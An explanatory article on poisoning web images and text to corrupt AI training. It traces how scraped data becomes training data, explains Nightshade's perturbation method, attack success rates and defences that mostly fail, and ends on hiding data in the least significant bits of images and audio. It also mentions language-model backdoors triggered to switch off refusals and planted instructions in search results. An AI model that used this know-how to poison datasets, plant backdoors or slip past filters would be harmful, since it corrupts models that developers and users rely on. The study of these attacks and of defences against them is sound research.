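# Poisoning web text, images and audio to corrupt future AI training, and whether the changes can be hidden in low-order bits

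## What is data poisoning, and how does published work become training data?

Data poisoning means altering training data so that an AI model trained on it behaves differently than it otherwise would. Developers train large models mostly on text, pictures and recordings that they copy in bulk from the web, where people put them for other reasons. In principle, anyone who publishes online can therefore attempt poisoning. Computer-security researchers developed the idea in the 2000s while studying worm detectors and spam filters. Illustrators, website owners and campaigners have since used it against the companies that build image generators and chatbots.

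Mignon Zakuga illustrates book covers and makes art for video games. Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works* reports that before she uploads a picture, she runs it through Nightshade, a program that alters pixels to mislead image generators that train on them, and then through Glaze, which masks her personal style. This can take hours for a single picture. Visitors see more or less the picture she made, though she sometimes notices the changes herself. The article doesn't cover what happens to her files after the upload. A crawler, which is a program that visits web pages and saves what it finds, could then copy an altered picture and its caption from her portfolio.

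The copy affects a model only if somebody trains that model on it. Training automatically adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, using many examples. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses very large and mostly scraped datasets, in which Zakuga's picture would be one among hundreds of millions or billions. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set, where her picture might be one of a handful. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) describe home users who fine-tune their own copy of an image generator on 10 to 20 pictures by a single artist to imitate her. Glaze defends against those users, while Nightshade targets the base model that everybody shares.

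Developers often continue training an existing model on newly collected data, because training one from scratch is expensive. Shan and colleagues estimate that the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of processor time, or $600,000. A picture posted today can therefore be used to train a model whose initial training ended long ago.

### Aims and labels

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies poisoning as an attack on the training stage of machine learning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The attacker may have any of three goals.

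General degradation, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes a model worse on ordinary inputs. The earliest attacks were of this type. In 2006, researchers sent fake network traffic to a system that learned to recognise computer worms. In 2008, another group wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began to discard legitimate mail. Operators can usually detect this damage because the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs falls.

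Targeted poisoning makes a model wrong about one chosen concept, fact or input. For example, a poisoned image generator might draw a cat whenever it is asked for a dog, but otherwise work normally. Ordinary accuracy scores may barely change, and NIST calls these attacks notoriously hard to defend against.

A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase or pattern, called a trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed the labels on those pictures to a chosen class. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into that class. In a language model, the trigger might be a word that switches off the model's refusals. Backdoors require more from an attacker than the other two, since somebody has to supply the trigger once the model is in use. They are of little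 use to an artist who wants to spoil a generator for its ordinary customers, because those customers never supply the trigger.

A poisoned picture needs a caption (or, for a classifier, a label), which may be accurate or false. In dirty-label poisoning, it is visibly wrong. To attack the concept "dog", Shan and colleagues choose an unrelated concept, such as "cat", and pair captions that contain the word "dog" and don't mention cats with pictures that show cats and no dogs. The false caption can go in the page's alt-text, which most visitors never see because browsers normally display it only when the picture fails to load. Screen readers read alt-text aloud, however, so blind visitors who use them hear the wrong description.

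In clean-label poisoning, the caption still looks correct to a person, and the altered pixels contain the error. Zakuga's pictures are clean-label as long as she describes them truthfully. NIST uses a slightly different definition, in which a clean-label attacker has no control over the labels. That suits cases such as malware detection, where antivirus software does the labelling. It suits the web less well, because an artist writes her own captions and may choose to keep them honest, and anyone inspecting the data can judge only by how the image and caption look together.

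### What poisoning is not

People often use the word for three other things.

Data poisoning can be confused with evasion, which means fooling a finished model with an altered input. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and an image classifier misclassified them. The classifier itself was unchanged and would classify the same signs correctly without the stickers. Evasion and clean-label poisoning are easy to confuse because both rely on perturbations, which are small changes to pixel or sound values, usually computed to have a large effect on a model. They differ in whether the altered file is used during training or afterwards.

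Planting text for a chatbot to find by live search is also different from data poisoning. Many chatbots search the web when answering and add the text of the pages they find to the model's input. A false claim on such a page, or a hidden instruction (which NIST calls indirect prompt injection), can change the answer without changing the model's weights. It can work as soon as the search tool finds the page, but it affects only conversations in which the page turns up, and it stops when the page disappears. Poisoned training data has no effect until a developer trains on the page and releases the resulting model, and deleting the page afterward does not undo the effect. A chatbot repeating a planted falsehood is therefore weak evidence of poisoning, and checking would require asking again with search turned off.

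Blocking a crawler withholds data from a model without corrupting the data it does train on. The milder methods are opt-out lists and do-not-crawl requests, which Shan and colleagues describe as unenforceable and easy to ignore. Stronger ones include log-in pages, paywalls and software that detects and blocks scrapers. Scientific American reports that log-in pages and paywalls shrink an artist's audience, and that the software does not always stop large scraping operations.

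### The path of a picture

The companies behind the best-known commercial models publish little about their training data. Open datasets are much better documented, and Zakuga's picture is easiest to trace through two of them: LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion picture-and-text pairs from 2022, and MONET, a 2026 dataset built partly from LAION's data.

LAION started with snapshots from Common Crawl, an organisation that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. Each snapshot had around 3 billion pages at the time LAION used them. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, searched the snapshots for HTML image tags and kept those with alt-text. At this point each training example is a web address and a line of text, and LAION has not yet downloaded the image.

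Next, about 300 small rented machines downloaded the images, each taking 10 to 15 minutes per 10,000 links. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), which describes how LAION and a similar dataset, DataComp, were made, explains that an image-text pair is dropped if its download fails.

LAION then discarded pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, and tested whether the picture and text in each remaining pair belonged together. The test used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture into one list of numbers, u, and a text into another, v, so that the lists for a matching picture and text point in similar directions. The score is the cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. LAION removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26. This test alone removed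 about 90% of some 50 billion pairs.

LAION published the survivors as a list of addresses, texts and scores, without the pictures. Anyone who wants to train on them downloads the files again and usually filters them again. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, did so with nine sources, among them the English part of LAION, and counted what was left after each stage:

| Stage | What it takes out | Pairs left |
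|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | | 2.9 billion |
| Size and appearance | In the two largest sources, pictures below 512 × 512 pixels or below 5.0 on an automatic score for visual appeal; then copies within each source | 121.1 million |
| Safety | Pictures that any one of three detectors flags as sexual or otherwise unsuitable, and pictures that LAION itself later withdrew | 118.6 million |
| Duplicates | Copies and near-copies across sources | 111.5 million |
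| Origin | Remaining small pictures, pictures from a blocklist of sites such as stock-photo agencies, and likely watermarks | 103.8 million |

Of the 2.1 billion pairs that came from LAION, 46.3 million reached the end, or roughly 2 in 100.

The pipeline removes duplicates in two passes. The first computes a short fingerprint of each picture from its coarsest features, so copies that differ only in compression or scale get nearly identical fingerprints. The second uses a neural network built for copy detection to find copies the fingerprints miss, such as crops, mirror images and pictures with shifted colours. Where two pictures score above 0.75 for similarity, the pipeline keeps the one with the higher resolution and visual appeal.

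Zakuga's picture may enter a training set without her caption. Aubin and colleagues used four vision-language models, which describe pictures in words, to write new captions for every picture that remained. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the developers of Qwen-Image, a released image generator, trained it on website captions, captions from a captioning model and blends of the two, because website captions include names of plants and cartoon characters that the captioning model does not supply. They also filtered out images with blur, extreme brightness, unnatural colour or overly complex texture, the last because it often indicates noise.

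Developers then convert, resize and compress the pictures. The pipeline in *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) converts every picture to RGB, with one value each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Qwen-Image's developers resized pictures to about 256 × 256 pixels early in training, then used larger versions at 640 and later 1,328 pixels. A feature extractor, the part of a model that turns an image or sound into the numbers the rest of the model works with, then compresses each picture into a much smaller grid. MONET comes with these grids already computed, so a developer can train on them without opening the picture files. Details vary between projects, but the general order is common. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, finds similar sequences behind several recent generators, and *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes one that kept about 1.3 billion pairs.

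Training comes last. In Qwen-Image's case the program takes the compressed picture, x₀, and a grid of random noise, x₁, and mixes them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

xₜ = t·x₀ + (1 − t)·x₁

The model receives the mixture and the caption and estimates the difference x₀ − x₁, which is in effect the direction from noise back to picture. The program measures the squared error of that estimate and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Over very many pictures, the model learns which directions go with which words, and eventually it can make a picture from pure noise and a request. Zakuga's altered picture contributes some of these many small adjustments.

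### The path of a web page

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways that dataset builders distribute web data. They publish either a list of links that each user downloads afresh, as with LAION's images, or a stored snapshot, as with Common Crawl and Wikipedia. A language-model developer who works from a snapshot doesn't download the pages again, and so gets the text as it was when the crawler copied it, even if the owner has since changed the page.

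When a crawler visits a blog post, for example, it saves the page's code, and an extraction program strips out scripts, menus, advertisements and cookie notices to leave the main text. Filters then drop pages in unwanted languages, very short pages and pages that resemble spam. Another program deletes repeated documents or passages. A tokenizer splits the remaining text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with a number.

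In pretraining, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and the training program adjusts the weights to make p larger. Suppose a blog post names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Training on it makes "Sydney" slightly more probable after the words "the capital of Australia is", and training on each page with the right answer does the same for "Canberra".

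### The creator as attacker

An ordinary creator controls her own files, the captions she writes and the pages she puts them on. Shan and colleagues assume an attacker in almost the same position, who can add a small number of image-caption pairs to the training data, can edit both the image and the caption, and has no access to the rest of the training process. They also assume the attacker has an open-source image generator for computing the perturbation, and Nightshade includes one. Some earlier work on backdoors in image generators gave the attacker power over the training procedure, so we can infer little from it about what an illustrator can do.

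She does not control whether anyone collects her work, what other data is included with it, or how the developer trains. The question of collection is easy to overlook because most experiments begin with the poison already in the dataset. Carlini and colleagues complained that a very large body of research presumes an adversary can modify the training data and then asks only how much harm follows.

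If a training set is a list of links, the owner of a listed picture can still replace it, because a developer who downloads it next year receives whatever file is then at that address. She cannot change the caption on the list or get unlisted pictures added. Scientific American warns that it is too late to cloak a picture once a training set has absorbed it, which is true of stored copies but only partly true of lists of links.

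People publish poisoned material for different reasons. Artists such as Zakuga poison pictures to protect their style and income, or to make unlicensed copying cost more than a licence. Site owners angry at crawlers for ignoring their requests send them junk text. Opponents of AI want to make the models worse, and one such effort, Poison Fountain, gives websites corrupted text to pass on to crawlers. Propagandists publish falsehoods in bulk in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. Criminals probably want a narrower effect, such as a programming assistant that recommends insecure code.

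## How can an altered picture teach an image generator the wrong thing?

Computer scientists at the University of Chicago developed Nightshade, the program that Mignon Zakuga runs on her illustrations, and first posted their paper in 2023. Nightshade makes clean-label poison by altering a truthfully captioned picture of a dog so that, in training, it has roughly the effect of a picture of a cat captioned "dog". A generator trained on enough of these pictures draws a cat, or something unrecognisable, when a user asks for a dog.

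Shan and colleagues argue that the amount of poison needed to corrupt an image generator shouldn't be measured against the size of its whole dataset. That comparison supported the common view before 2023 that large generators were impractical to poison. Backdoor attacks on classifiers required poisoning more than 5% of the training data, degrading a model's general performance required about 20%, and one backdoor attack on an image generator poisoned half the dataset. Generators train on hundreds of millions of pictures, so even 1% would mean millions of poisoned files.

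### Concept sparsity

An attacker who wants to corrupt what an image generator learns about dogs only has to outweigh the clean pictures of dogs in its training data. Each concept accounts for a very small fraction of that data, a property Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. They measured it by counting how many captions contain each noun in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B with 600 million picture-and-text pairs. More than 92% of the nouns each appear in under 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000 pictures, and "dog" appears in about 0.1%.

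Counting only captions that contain a given word misses pictures of the same concept under another name, since a picture captioned "puppy" also shows what a dog looks like. The group therefore also counted captions containing related nouns. They used CLIP, the model that LAION used to match pictures with text, to turn each noun into a point in space, and treated two nouns as related if their points were less than 4.8 units apart, a threshold they took from the distances between synonyms. This raised the share of captions from 0.024% to 0.93% for "neon", but only from 0.0087% to 0.012% for "alien". More than 92% of concepts still stayed below 0.2%.

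The abstract puts the number of pictures per concept "on the order of thousands", which is too low for commonly used words. The rarest of the ten popular words whose frequencies the paper lists, "alien", accounts for only 0.0087% of the dataset, but the dataset has 600 million pictures, so that is still about 52,000.

### The baseline: wrong captions

Shan and colleagues first tried plain dirty-label poisoning, in which a picture of a cat carries a caption about a dog. They tested it on four generators, which they later used for Nightshade as well. They trained one from scratch on 1 million pairs from a public dataset called Conceptual Captions, which took eight days per model on a data-centre graphics processor. The other three were existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd. The group updated each of these on 100,000 random pairs from LAION with the poison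 mixed in. (An appendix gives 50,000 pairs.)

The Nightshade researchers attacked 121 concepts (91 everyday objects and 30 art styles). To score the finished version of Nightshade, they asked each poisoned model for 1,000 pictures of the targeted concept and had CLIP sort each picture into one of the objects or styles. The attack succeeded on a picture if CLIP sorted it into anything other than the requested concept. With unpoisoned models, this happened less than 8% of the time. The researchers also paid 185 people to rate how well the pictures matched the request. Neither measure requires the model to draw what the attacker intended, so an attack meant to turn dogs into cats can count as a success if the model draws mangled dogs.

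The model trained from scratch had seen an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each concept. Adding 500 miscaptioned pictures gave a success rate of 77% by CLIP and 82% by human raters, and adding 1,000 raised it to 92% and 98%. The three existing models had learned each concept from far more pictures, 986,000 on average, but 750 miscaptioned pictures in the update still gave a success rate of about 85%, and 1,000 gave over 90%. Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style fills the whole picture and an object only part of it. Concepts that appeared less often in the training data were also easier to corrupt, and counting related words along with the concept's own word predicted this better than counting that word alone.

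A thousand pictures is still a lot for one artist, who can't know which of her pages a crawler will copy. Wrong captions are also easy to catch. In the group's test, a filter using a CLIP-style model to score how well each picture matched its caption caught 89% of the miscaptioned pairs while wrongly rejecting 10% of the clean ones.

### How Nightshade makes a poisoned picture

Nightshade has to keep the effect of a wrong caption while making the picture and caption match. The attacker picks a concept to spoil, C (here "dog"), and an unrelated destination concept, A (here "cat").

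The program starts with a collection of real pictures and their captions. It ranks the captions by how close they are to C and keeps the top 5,000. To measure closeness, it uses the text encoder of an open-source generator, which is the part that turns words into numbers. If C is "dog", a caption that is mostly about a dog ranks above one that mentions a dog in passing. The program then picks captions at random from those 5,000, so a defender can't find the same pictures by repeating the procedure.

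Next, it prompts the generator with "a photo of a cat" many times. The resulting pictures, called anchor images, show typical cats as the generator draws them, so they are more alike than cat photographs from the web would be.

Finally, the program takes the real dog picture that belongs to each chosen caption, pairs it with one anchor, and looks for a small change to the dog picture that makes its features resemble the anchor's:

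minimise over δ: D(F(x + δ), F(xₐ)), subject to ‖δ‖ < p

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the real picture of a dog, and δ is the perturbation, a set of small amounts to add to or subtract from its pixel values. The artist publishes x + δ with the original caption.
- xₐ is the anchor image of a cat.
- F is the feature extractor of the attacker's generator. F(x + δ) is therefore the altered dog as the generator receives it in training, and F(xₐ) is the cat.
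- D is the distance between the two sets of features. Minimising over δ means trying different perturbations until that distance is as small as possible.
- ‖δ‖ is how visible the change is, and p is the most that the attacker will allow.

Shan and colleagues measure how visible the changes are with LPIPS, which runs the original and altered pictures through a neural network and compares the results. They use it because it agrees with human judgement better than comparing pixels one by one, and they set the limit, p, to 0.07. The limit applies to how different the picture looks as a whole, so the changes are not confined to the lowest bits of each pixel value.

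In practice the program turns the limit into a penalty and minimises a single quantity:

‖F(x + δ) − F(xₐ)‖² + α · max(‖δ‖ − p, 0)

The squared distance shrinks as the dog's features approach the cat's. The penalty is zero while the change stays within the budget and grows once the change exceeds it, and α sets how heavily the excess counts. The program adjusts δ 500 times for each picture, which took 94 seconds on average on the group's graphics card.

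The alteration works because most current generators train on the feature extractor's compressed grid (x₀ in the previous section's training formula), not on pixels. Nightshade alters a picture of a dog so that x₀ moves towards the grid of a cat, but leaves the caption about a dog unchanged. The training program then adjusts the weights to connect "dog" with features that are partly a cat's.

The perturbation alone doesn't explain why so few pictures suffice. When the group adapted Glaze, their earlier tool, to the same task, it also shifted each picture's features, but a successful attack took about 800 pictures, hardly better than using wrong captions. They attribute the difference to the consistency of Nightshade's data. Clean pictures of dogs vary in breed, pose and setting, and their captions vary in wording, so the adjustments they cause partly cancel out. Nightshade's captions concentrate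 on one concept and its anchors are all typical examples of another, so the adjustments mostly point the same way.

### What the poisoned models drew

With 50 Nightshade pictures in the training data, 70% to 80% of attacks succeeded across the four generators. On SDXL, the success rate was 85% with 100 pictures, 96% with 200 and 97% with 300. A separate set of runs with 200 pictures had a 91% success rate. The paper bases its headline claim on these experiments, which is that fewer than 100 pictures can control what SDXL draws for a concept.

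Even when a poisoned model generated the right concept, the picture was often poor, such as a dog with six legs. Human raters called only 40% of these images usable after 25 poisoned pictures, and only 20% after 50. The researchers also mapped which part of an image the model associated with each word. The map for "hat" showed the outline of a hat in a clean model and a banana in a model poisoned to replace hats with bananas.

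A user might hope to avoid the poison by asking for a "big puppy". Shan and colleagues tested this on SDXL by poisoning one concept and measuring failures on others, sorted by their distance from it in the model's text space:

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Failures with 100 poisoned pictures | With 200 | With 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
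| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Near-synonyms of the poisoned word fail almost as often as the word does. Concepts at a distance of more than 9 fail no more often than in an unpoisoned model, so the great majority of concepts are unaffected. The damage also reaches some phrases that are far from the poisoned one by this measure but often appear with it in captions. A model poisoned on "fantasy art" also failed on requests for paintings by Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, even though they didn't mention fantasy art. After an art style was poisoned with 200 pictures, over 91% of requests that named only an artist who works in that style failed. Someone who poisons a style therefore also affects requests for other artists who never agreed to it.

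The wording of the request made little difference. Requests for a dog in the Amazon rainforest, from behind, in the style of Van Gogh or in blue failed 89% to 91% of the time, and requests of more than 30 words failed over 80% of the time. Separate attacks also combined. After the group poisoned "dog" towards "cat" and "fantasy art" towards "impressionism", a request that used both poisoned terms produced a cat in an impressionist style.

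An artist usually doesn't know which generator will train on her pictures, so the group also computed perturbations with one of the four models and trained a different one on the poisoned pictures. With 200 of them, the success rate ranged from 72% to 90%, compared with 87% to 96% when the two models were the same. Perturbations made with SDXL transferred best, with a success rate of at least 85% on each of the other models, probably because a better model extracts more general features. All four generators date from 2023 or earlier, so these results don't show whether a perturbation made with SDXL would work on a much newer one.

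### When many concepts are poisoned at once

The most dramatic result came from attacking many concepts in the same model, with 100 poisoned pictures for each. For ordinary requests, the group measured how well pictures matched the text, using CLIP (higher is better), and how far the pictures as a set differed from real photographs, using FID (lower is better). The share of poison in the table does not come from the paper and is calculated by assuming an update of 100,000 clean pictures.

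| SDXL update | Share of pictures that are poisoned | Match with text | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 concepts | 9% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 concepts | 20% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 concepts | 33% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Random noise, for comparison | | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 concepts poisoned, pictures of a person or a seashell were visibly worse, although nobody had attacked those words. At 500 to 1,000, the output looked like noise. This general degradation is the goal that would most appeal to an opponent of AI, but it took a share of poison that researchers had already considered impractical. If the update had only 50,000 clean pictures, as the appendix says, the shares are even higher, at 17%, 33% and 50%.

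The model trained from scratch reached a comparable state (0.24 and 36.1) with 500 poisoned concepts. That is 50,000 poisoned pictures alongside 1 million clean ones, or about 5% of the total. If the same proportion held for a dataset of 600 million pictures, attackers would need to get about 30 million poisoned pictures into it.

Shan and colleagues left the cause of the collapse to future work but suspected that mismatched pictures and text damage the layers that connect words with parts of an image. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), which studies backdoors in image generators, calls the collapse "implosion" and similarly attributes it to training data that connects one concept with several incompatible kinds of picture. The paper looks for ways to plant many backdoors without ruining the model, which is the opposite of an activist's goal.

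### Filters that the group tried

Shan and colleagues also tried to stop Nightshade, their own attack. They used 300 poisoned pictures per concept and assumed that the developer knows how Nightshade works and has the generator that made the perturbations.

Filtering by training error assumes that a clean model should produce high errors on poisoned image-caption pairs. The group computed the error on each pair and discarded the pairs with the highest errors. At a threshold that also discarded 10% of clean pairs, the filter caught 47% of the poisoned pairs but lowered the attack's success rate by less than 5%. Many clean pictures on the web are unusual enough to produce high errors too, and the 159 poisoned pictures that remained were more than enough for the attack to work.

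The matching test that caught 89% of miscaptioned pictures caught only 47% of Nightshade's, again discarding 10% of clean pairs. It lowered the attack's success by less than 4%. According to the group, a matching model learns which words go with a picture and relies on its general content, while a generator's feature extractor learns to reconstruct a picture and needs its fine detail. A perturbation can therefore mislead the extractor and barely affect the matching model. LAION's own filter uses a matching model, so it probably removes many dirty-label pairs but lets most Nightshade pictures through.

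Recaptioning does little against Nightshade because the poisoned images already have correct captions. When the group replaced all the captions with new ones from BLIP, an automatic captioning model, the attack's success fell by less than 6%, because BLIP generally described a poisoned dog as a dog. Recaptioning should work much better against miscaptioned pictures, such as a cat captioned as a dog, since a captioning model would describe the cat correctly. Recaptioning has become common, as in the MONET dataset, where it would presumably undo false alt-text and leave Nightshade intact.

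Two other filters did little better. A developer could watch for a sudden rise in pictures of one concept, though such a rise is hard to tell from normal variation. Between two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30%. Adding 300 poisoned pictures to the 1-million-pair dataset changed the frequency by less than 30% for over 91% of concepts. A search for pictures that push the weights in unusual directions found under 32% of the poison, and again discarded 10% of clean pictures.

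Wrongly rejecting clean pictures matters more at full scale. In a dataset of 600 million pairs with 12,000 poisoned pictures, a filter that catches 47% of the poisoned pictures and rejects 10% of the clean ones would remove about 5,600 poisoned pictures and 60 million clean ones (calculated from those rates).

But these were general-purpose filters, and the group acknowledges that a matching model built for the purpose might do better. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) give reason to expect so in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, which found that the perturbations from Nightshade and Glaze have a regular structure that makes them consistently detectable. Applying one tool after the other, as Zakuga does, made that structure more detectable. Removal tools such as LightShed exploit the same regularity.

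Shan told Keegan in *Meet Nightshade* that filtering is a partial win for artists, because the company then discards pictures the artists didn't want it to use. That is true if the developer detects altered pictures and drops them, but not if it removes the alterations and trains on the pictures anyway.

### How many poisoned dogs would it take?

Shan and colleagues added more and more clean pictures of a concept to the training data for their from-scratch model and recorded how much poison it took to reach 90% success. The amount rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures, and on average the poison had to equal about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. This result is a better guide to training a large generator from scratch than the claim about fewer than 100 pictures, which does not describe that case.

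The rest of this calculation is arithmetic, not an experimental result. About 0.1% of LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million pictures, or 600,000, are clean pictures of dogs, and 2% of that is 12,000. An update of 100,000 pictures with the same proportion of dogs contains only about 100 clean pictures of them. Adding 100 poisoned pictures of dogs would therefore poison about half of the dog pictures in that update.

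The same calculation for other words shows how much depends on the target. Apart from "dog", the shares include related words:

| Concept | Share of captions | Clean pictures in 600 million | 2% of those | Clean pictures in an update of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,440 | 12 |
| Fantasy | 0.047% | 282,000 | 5,640 | 47 |
| Dog (this word only) | 0.1% | 600,000 | 12,000 | 100 |
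| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,480 | 104 |
| Face | 0.85% | 5.1 million | 102,000 | 850 |
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 | 3,280 |

The figure for "dog" is probably too low, because the 2% relation also covers related pictures, and pictures with "puppy" or "husky" in their captions would add to the 600,000.

So the headline figure comes from a small update to an existing model. Even so, a hundred poisoned pictures undid much of what SDXL had learned about each concept from a very large number of clean ones. This suggests that the mix of pictures in the latest round of training matters more than everything the model saw before. The experiment roughly matches the situation of a small company that adapts a public model using tens of thousands of scraped pictures, but not that of a large developer that pretrains on hundreds of millions or updates its model with many millions.

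For those developers, 12,000 is a rough estimate at best. The 2% relation comes from a model trained on about 1 million pairs, and applying it to 600 million assumes that it still holds with 600 times as much data. The relation is imprecise even at the smaller scale, where 2% of the 2,260 clean pictures per concept is 45, but the paper reports only 70% to 80% success with 50 poisoned pictures. Artists would also have to publish more than 12,000 pictures to get that many into the training set, because crawlers and filters discard most pictures.

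The experiments also altered every poisoned picture of a concept towards the same target. If twelve thousand artists each altered one picture of a dog, some towards cats and others towards cars or bananas, they would lose much of the consistency Nightshade relies on. Shan and colleagues suggest that copyright owners could coordinate on shared terms, with Disney, for example, poisoning "Cinderella" and joining others to poison "mermaid". A single publisher could poison a rare concept much more easily and without coordinating, because few other people depict it and fewer altered pictures are needed.

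To test how long the poison lasts, the group took a copy of Stable Diffusion 2 that they had poisoned with 500 pictures and continued training it on clean data alone. After 200,000 clean pictures, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. But if 0.1% of those pictures showed dogs, they would include only about 200 dog pictures, fewer than the 500 poisoned ones, so the test doesn't show whether the damage would survive an update of normal commercial size.

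### Glaze

Zakuga also uses Glaze, the same group's defence against people who imitate an artist by fine-tuning a generator on that artist's work. *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025) describes Glaze as a way to make the fine-tuned model learn a different style.

Martin and colleagues explain that Glaze chooses a target style by comparing the artist's style with those of artists whose work is in the public domain. It picks one that is neither too close to hers, which would protect her little, nor too distant, which would require visible changes. It then makes a hidden copy of her picture in the target style, keeping the content and most of the composition, and looks for a small change to the original that brings its features close to those of the copy. If she paints in soft watercolour and the target is a heavy oil style, the published picture still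 looks like watercolour to people, but the imitator's model tends to produce the oil style when asked for her work.

Glaze's last step is nearly the same optimisation as Nightshade's, but the target is a restyled copy of the same picture instead of a cat. The main difference is that an imitator may use only 10 to 20 pictures, all of them altered if the artist has glazed everything she posts, so she doesn't have to outweigh hundreds of thousands of clean pictures by other people. Glaze protects only her style, but it doesn't depend on a future version of a commercial model, since an imitator can fine-tune an existing one at any time.

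Stronger Glaze settings protect a picture better but make it look worse. In Shan's surveys, artists became less willing to post a glazed picture in place of the original as the perturbation budget rose. He also reports that Glaze still worked when an artist could alter only some of the pictures an imitator used, when the imitator's model had a different feature extractor, and after the imitator added noise or JPEG compression. Glaze's developers ran these tests themselves, and later removal tools have weakened the protection more than noise or compression did.

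### Independent tests

No outside group appears to have published a full replication of Nightshade's experiments, and no published study appears to test its perturbations on an image generator released in 2025 or 2026. Two studies come close enough to be useful.

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) developed a method for making image generators insert company logos into pictures, and tried Nightshade as an alternative. They perturbed varied pictures of dogs towards a single picture of a cat. When asked for a dog, the resulting model drew that cat and ignored the rest of the request, so "a dog playing in a pool" produced the cat and no pool. When they used varied pictures of cats as targets, the attack either stopped working or severely degraded the images.

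This conflicts with the original account, in which each poisoned picture has its own anchor and the model produces cats in many settings. The anchors may explain part of the conflict, because Shan and colleagues use typical cats drawn by the generator, which resemble one another more than an arbitrary set of cat pictures would. The scoring may also explain part of it, because a model that returned the same cat for every dog request would still score as a complete success. Jang and colleagues show example images but give no success rates, so their result justifies a proper replication but doesn't overturn the original findings.

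In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with an attack labelled Nightshade. They fine-tuned SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 2024 model with a newer design, on data with 2% of the examples poisoned. The poison was meant to add an unwanted feature to the pictures, such as making every "CEO" bald or every "fruit" a strawberry. The feature appeared in 44% to 91% of pictures from SDXL and 52% to 94% from Stable Diffusion 3.5, against at most 27% and 9% before poisoning. This is good evidence that poisoned fine-tuning data still works on a more recent design. It is weaker evidence about Nightshade itself, because Duan and colleagues write that the poisoned pictures at this stage directly contain the target concept, which suggests that the error was visible rather than hidden in a perturbation.

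The same study examines an obstacle to poisoning that the 2023 experiments did not include. Many recent generators go through a further stage of training, in which people or an automatic judge compare pictures and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. Duan and colleagues found no developer reports of this stage for models from before May 2025, but every model with a public technical report since August 2025 had it. They poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that it drew Donald Trump when asked for a "joker". As they then ran the extra stage with clean data, the poison's effect steadily weakened. However, their clean stage consisted of many different requests for jokers, the same concept they had poisoned. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has targeted would spread the same effort over thousands of concepts, and might repair each much less.

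## Could a model learn errors from the lowest bits of a file?

Nightshade limits how different an altered picture looks, but it can change any bit of a pixel value. The lowest bits are a more obvious place to hide changes. Steganography, which hides a message in an ordinary-looking file, can use them to fit a short novel's worth of false statements into one picture without visibly changing it. A model can learn from changes that small, but the meaning of the hidden text doesn't affect what it learns.

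### How a message fits into the lowest bits

A computer stores each pixel of an ordinary colour picture as three values, for red, green and blue. Each value is eight binary digits, or bits, so 182 is stored as 10110110. The leftmost bit is worth 128, the next 64, and so on down to the rightmost, the least significant bit (LSB), which is worth 1.

To hide a message, a program replaces the LSB of each value with one bit of the message. A value of 182 becomes 183, or 10110111, if the message bit is 1, and stays at 182 if the bit is 0, because its last bit is already 0. The letter S has the standard code 01010011, so it takes eight values, or a little under three pixels. To read the message, another program collects the last bits in the same order, groups them in eights and looks up the letters.

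A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 3,145,728 values and can therefore hold 393,216 bytes, or about 65,000 words of English. On average, half the message bits match the bits they replace, so half the values stay the same and the other half change by 1. The mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared changes, is then 0.5. Engineers usually convert this into a peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a higher number means a fainter change:

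10 · log₁₀(255² / 0.5) ≈ 51 dB

A person comparing the two pictures would almost certainly see no difference.

Audio files can hide data in the same way. CD-quality audio stores each sample as a 16-bit number between −32,768 and 32,767. A random message in the lowest bit of each sample adds noise about 90 dB below the loudest tone the file can hold, which is quieter than the background noise in most recordings. A stereo file with 44,100 samples per second in each channel can carry about 11,000 hidden bytes per second.

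Software can often detect changes to a file that people miss. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) points out that replacing the lowest bits disturbs their natural distribution and leaves detectable traces.

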